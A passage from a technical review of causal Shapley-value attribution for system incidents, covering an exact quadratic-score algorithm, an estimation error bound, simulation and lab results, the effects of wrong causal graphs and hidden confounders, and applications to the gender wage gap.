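Takada and Shingaki make the calculation fast by assuming that every variable is a linear function of earlier ones plus independent noise, and that the alarm score is at most quadratic in the variables, as many standard monitoring scores are. The average alarm score then depends only on means, variances and covariances, which the algorithm can pass from causes to effects without listing the coalitions.

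The algorithm replaces each player independently with probability $t$, measures how much replacing player $u$ changes the average, and averages this effect over $t$ from 0 to 1, which gives exactly the Shapley value. In the shop, replacing the visitor mix adds 4 points if purchase behaviour is old and 2 if it is new, so the average effect at a given $t$ is $4(1-t)+2t$, and its average over $t$ is 3. For $d$ variables, the average effect is a polynomial in $t$ of degree at most $2d-1$, so evaluating it at $d$ well-chosen points gives its exact average over $t$. The amount of computation grows as $d^4$. The algorithm took about 11 minutes on a system with 500 variables, which has 1,000 players and $2^{1000}$ coalitions.

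The exact algorithm still needs estimated mechanisms. Takada and Shingaki bound the resulting error in the score $\Phi_u$ of player $u$ by

$$|\hat\Phi_u-\Phi_u|\le\sum_{r\in\{0,1\}}\Bigl(L^{(r)}_{u,B}\,\eta^{(r)}_B+L^{(r)}_{u,\mu}\,\eta^{(r)}_\mu+L^{(r)}_{u,\omega}\,\eta^{(r)}_\omega\Bigr).$$

Here $r$ is 0 for the normal system and 1 for the incident. The three $\eta$ terms are the errors in the coefficients, noise means and noise variances. Each $L$ is the steepest slope of player $u$'s score with respect to those quantities along the straight line between their true and estimated values. The bound is deterministic, so it holds however the analyst obtained the estimates.

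Suppose average pressure rises from 1 to 3, temperature is $b$ times pressure plus mean-zero noise, and $b$ rises from 2 to 2.5. If the alarm score is the temperature, the change in pressure gets a score of $\frac12(3-1)(2+2.5)=4.5$ and the change in temperature's function gets $\frac12(2.5-2)(1+3)=1$. Now suppose the analyst estimates the new $b$ as 2.7, an error of 0.2. The slopes of the two scores with respect to the new $b$ are 1 and 2, so the bounds on their errors are 0.2 and 0.4. The scores become 4.7 and 1.4, so the errors equal the bounds.

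The slopes depend on the true parameters, so an analyst can't compute the bound from data without assuming limits on them. The error is also proportional to the errors in the mechanisms, whereas the multiply robust method benefits from having products of errors. A general version of the bound can require far more than $d^2\ln d$ held-out rows, where $d$ is the number of variables. For 100 variables, $d^2\ln d$ is about 46,000.

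Because incident data are scarce, Takada and Shingaki first fit a model of the normal system to a large sample and then estimate only how the incident differs from it. They simulated 30 systems with 100 variables and 10,000 normal rows. Five functions and five noise distributions had changed in ways that affected the alarm. The table shows how many of these changes the method ranked in the top five of their type. Relative error is the sum of the absolute errors divided by the sum of the absolute true scores.

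| Incident rows | Functions found | Noise changes found | Relative error, functions | Relative error, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 21% | 18% | 6.8 | 12.8 |
| 60 | 46% | 39% | 2.2 | 5.9 |
| 100 | 69% | 52% | 1.1 | 4.1 |

Fitting the incident system from its 100 rows alone found only 39% of the changed functions, so the normal data helped a lot. But the sizes of the scores were still useless, because every relative error in the table is above 1, the error from giving every player a score of zero.

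Tests on physical systems gave mixed results. In a light tunnel with 16 known interventions, the method always ranked the manipulated variable first. In a wind tunnel, it did so in 21 of 26 cases, while two simpler shift detectors succeeded in all 26. On protein data from cells, it ranked the intervention's target in the top three in only three of seven cases.

### Errors in the causal graph

Both methods assume that the analyst knows a correct causal order. If the order is wrong, even perfect estimates of every conditional distribution give the wrong scores. Suppose the shop's analyst reverses the arrow, so that purchases cause visitor type. The purchase rate then has no causes in the graph, so purchase behaviour gets the whole change of −2 and the visitor mix gets 0, instead of −5 and 3. Leaving the arrow out gives the same scores.

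An unnecessary arrow is less harmful if it does not contradict the true order. The true conditional distribution does not depend on the extra variable, so the arrow only makes estimation harder. This is why the method of Quintas-Martinez and colleagues needs only a causal order, not the complete graph.

Experiments with related methods gave similar results. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026), which attributes predictions along causal paths, reports that removing or reversing arrows reduced accuracy, while adding false ones did little harm. In *CAFÉ* (2025), a method for testing whether a model has forgotten data, random errors in 20% of the graph roughly doubled the errors in effect sizes, but the ranking score stayed at 0.89 or above, compared with 0.94 and 0.95 for the correct graphs. Rankings were less reliable in the simulations of Zhou and colleagues, where mechanism attribution failed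 to identify the root causes when the graph was wrong or lacked arrows.

Takada and Shingaki separated errors in the causal order from errors in the mechanisms in systems of five variables, learning the order from normal data. With 100 normal rows, mistakes in the order caused a relative error of 0.14 when the distributions were known exactly. Estimating the mechanisms as well raised the error to 2.11. With 400 rows, the learned order never caused an error, but the total error was still 1.12. Mechanism errors dominated here, although the simulated data had a form that makes the order unusually easy to learn.

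A hidden common cause can produce wrong scores even when the order is right. Let $U$ be an unobserved coin flip, with $Y=U$ in both systems and $X=U$ in the old system. In the new system, $X$ ignores $U$ and equals 1 with probability 0.8. The average of $Y$ is ½ in both systems, and $X$ never affects it, so both scores should be zero. But the observed relationship between $X$ and $Y$ has disappeared, so the analyst concludes that both mechanisms changed. Combining the new $X$ with the old relationship gives an average $Y$ of 0.8, and the scores become $+0.15$ and $-0.15$.

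*Beyond Conditional Independence* (Rahman, Lee and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by searching for causal models with hidden causes that reproduce both data sets, then working out which mechanisms must have changed. In a test on a web shop's software, the method's top candidate was a true root cause 88% of the time, compared with 75% for the best earlier method. The method does not score the effects of the changed mechanisms, and sometimes several answers fit the data. In the coin example, a change in $X$ alone and a change in both mechanisms fit the observed data equally well.

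Hidden causes could matter in the best-known application, the wage gap between men and women. Two studies, one by Budhathoki and colleagues and one by Quintas-Martinez and colleagues, assume that education affects occupation and that both affect pay. The first used 1994 census data on incomes above $50,000 and attributed almost the whole gap to differences in occupation between men and women with the same education. The second used hourly wages from 2015 and attributed most of the $7.91 gap to differences in pay between men and women with the same education and occupation. The data, outcomes and estimators all differ, so comparing the results does not show which estimator is better.

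Quintas-Martinez and colleagues argue that leaving out work experience does not bias their scores, because experience plausibly does not cause education or occupational choice. But time spent caring for children could affect both a woman's occupation and her pay within it. It would then be a hidden common cause that differs between the groups, and their assumptions rule out such causes. They suggest adapting existing sensitivity bounds to measure how much such a cause could change the scores.
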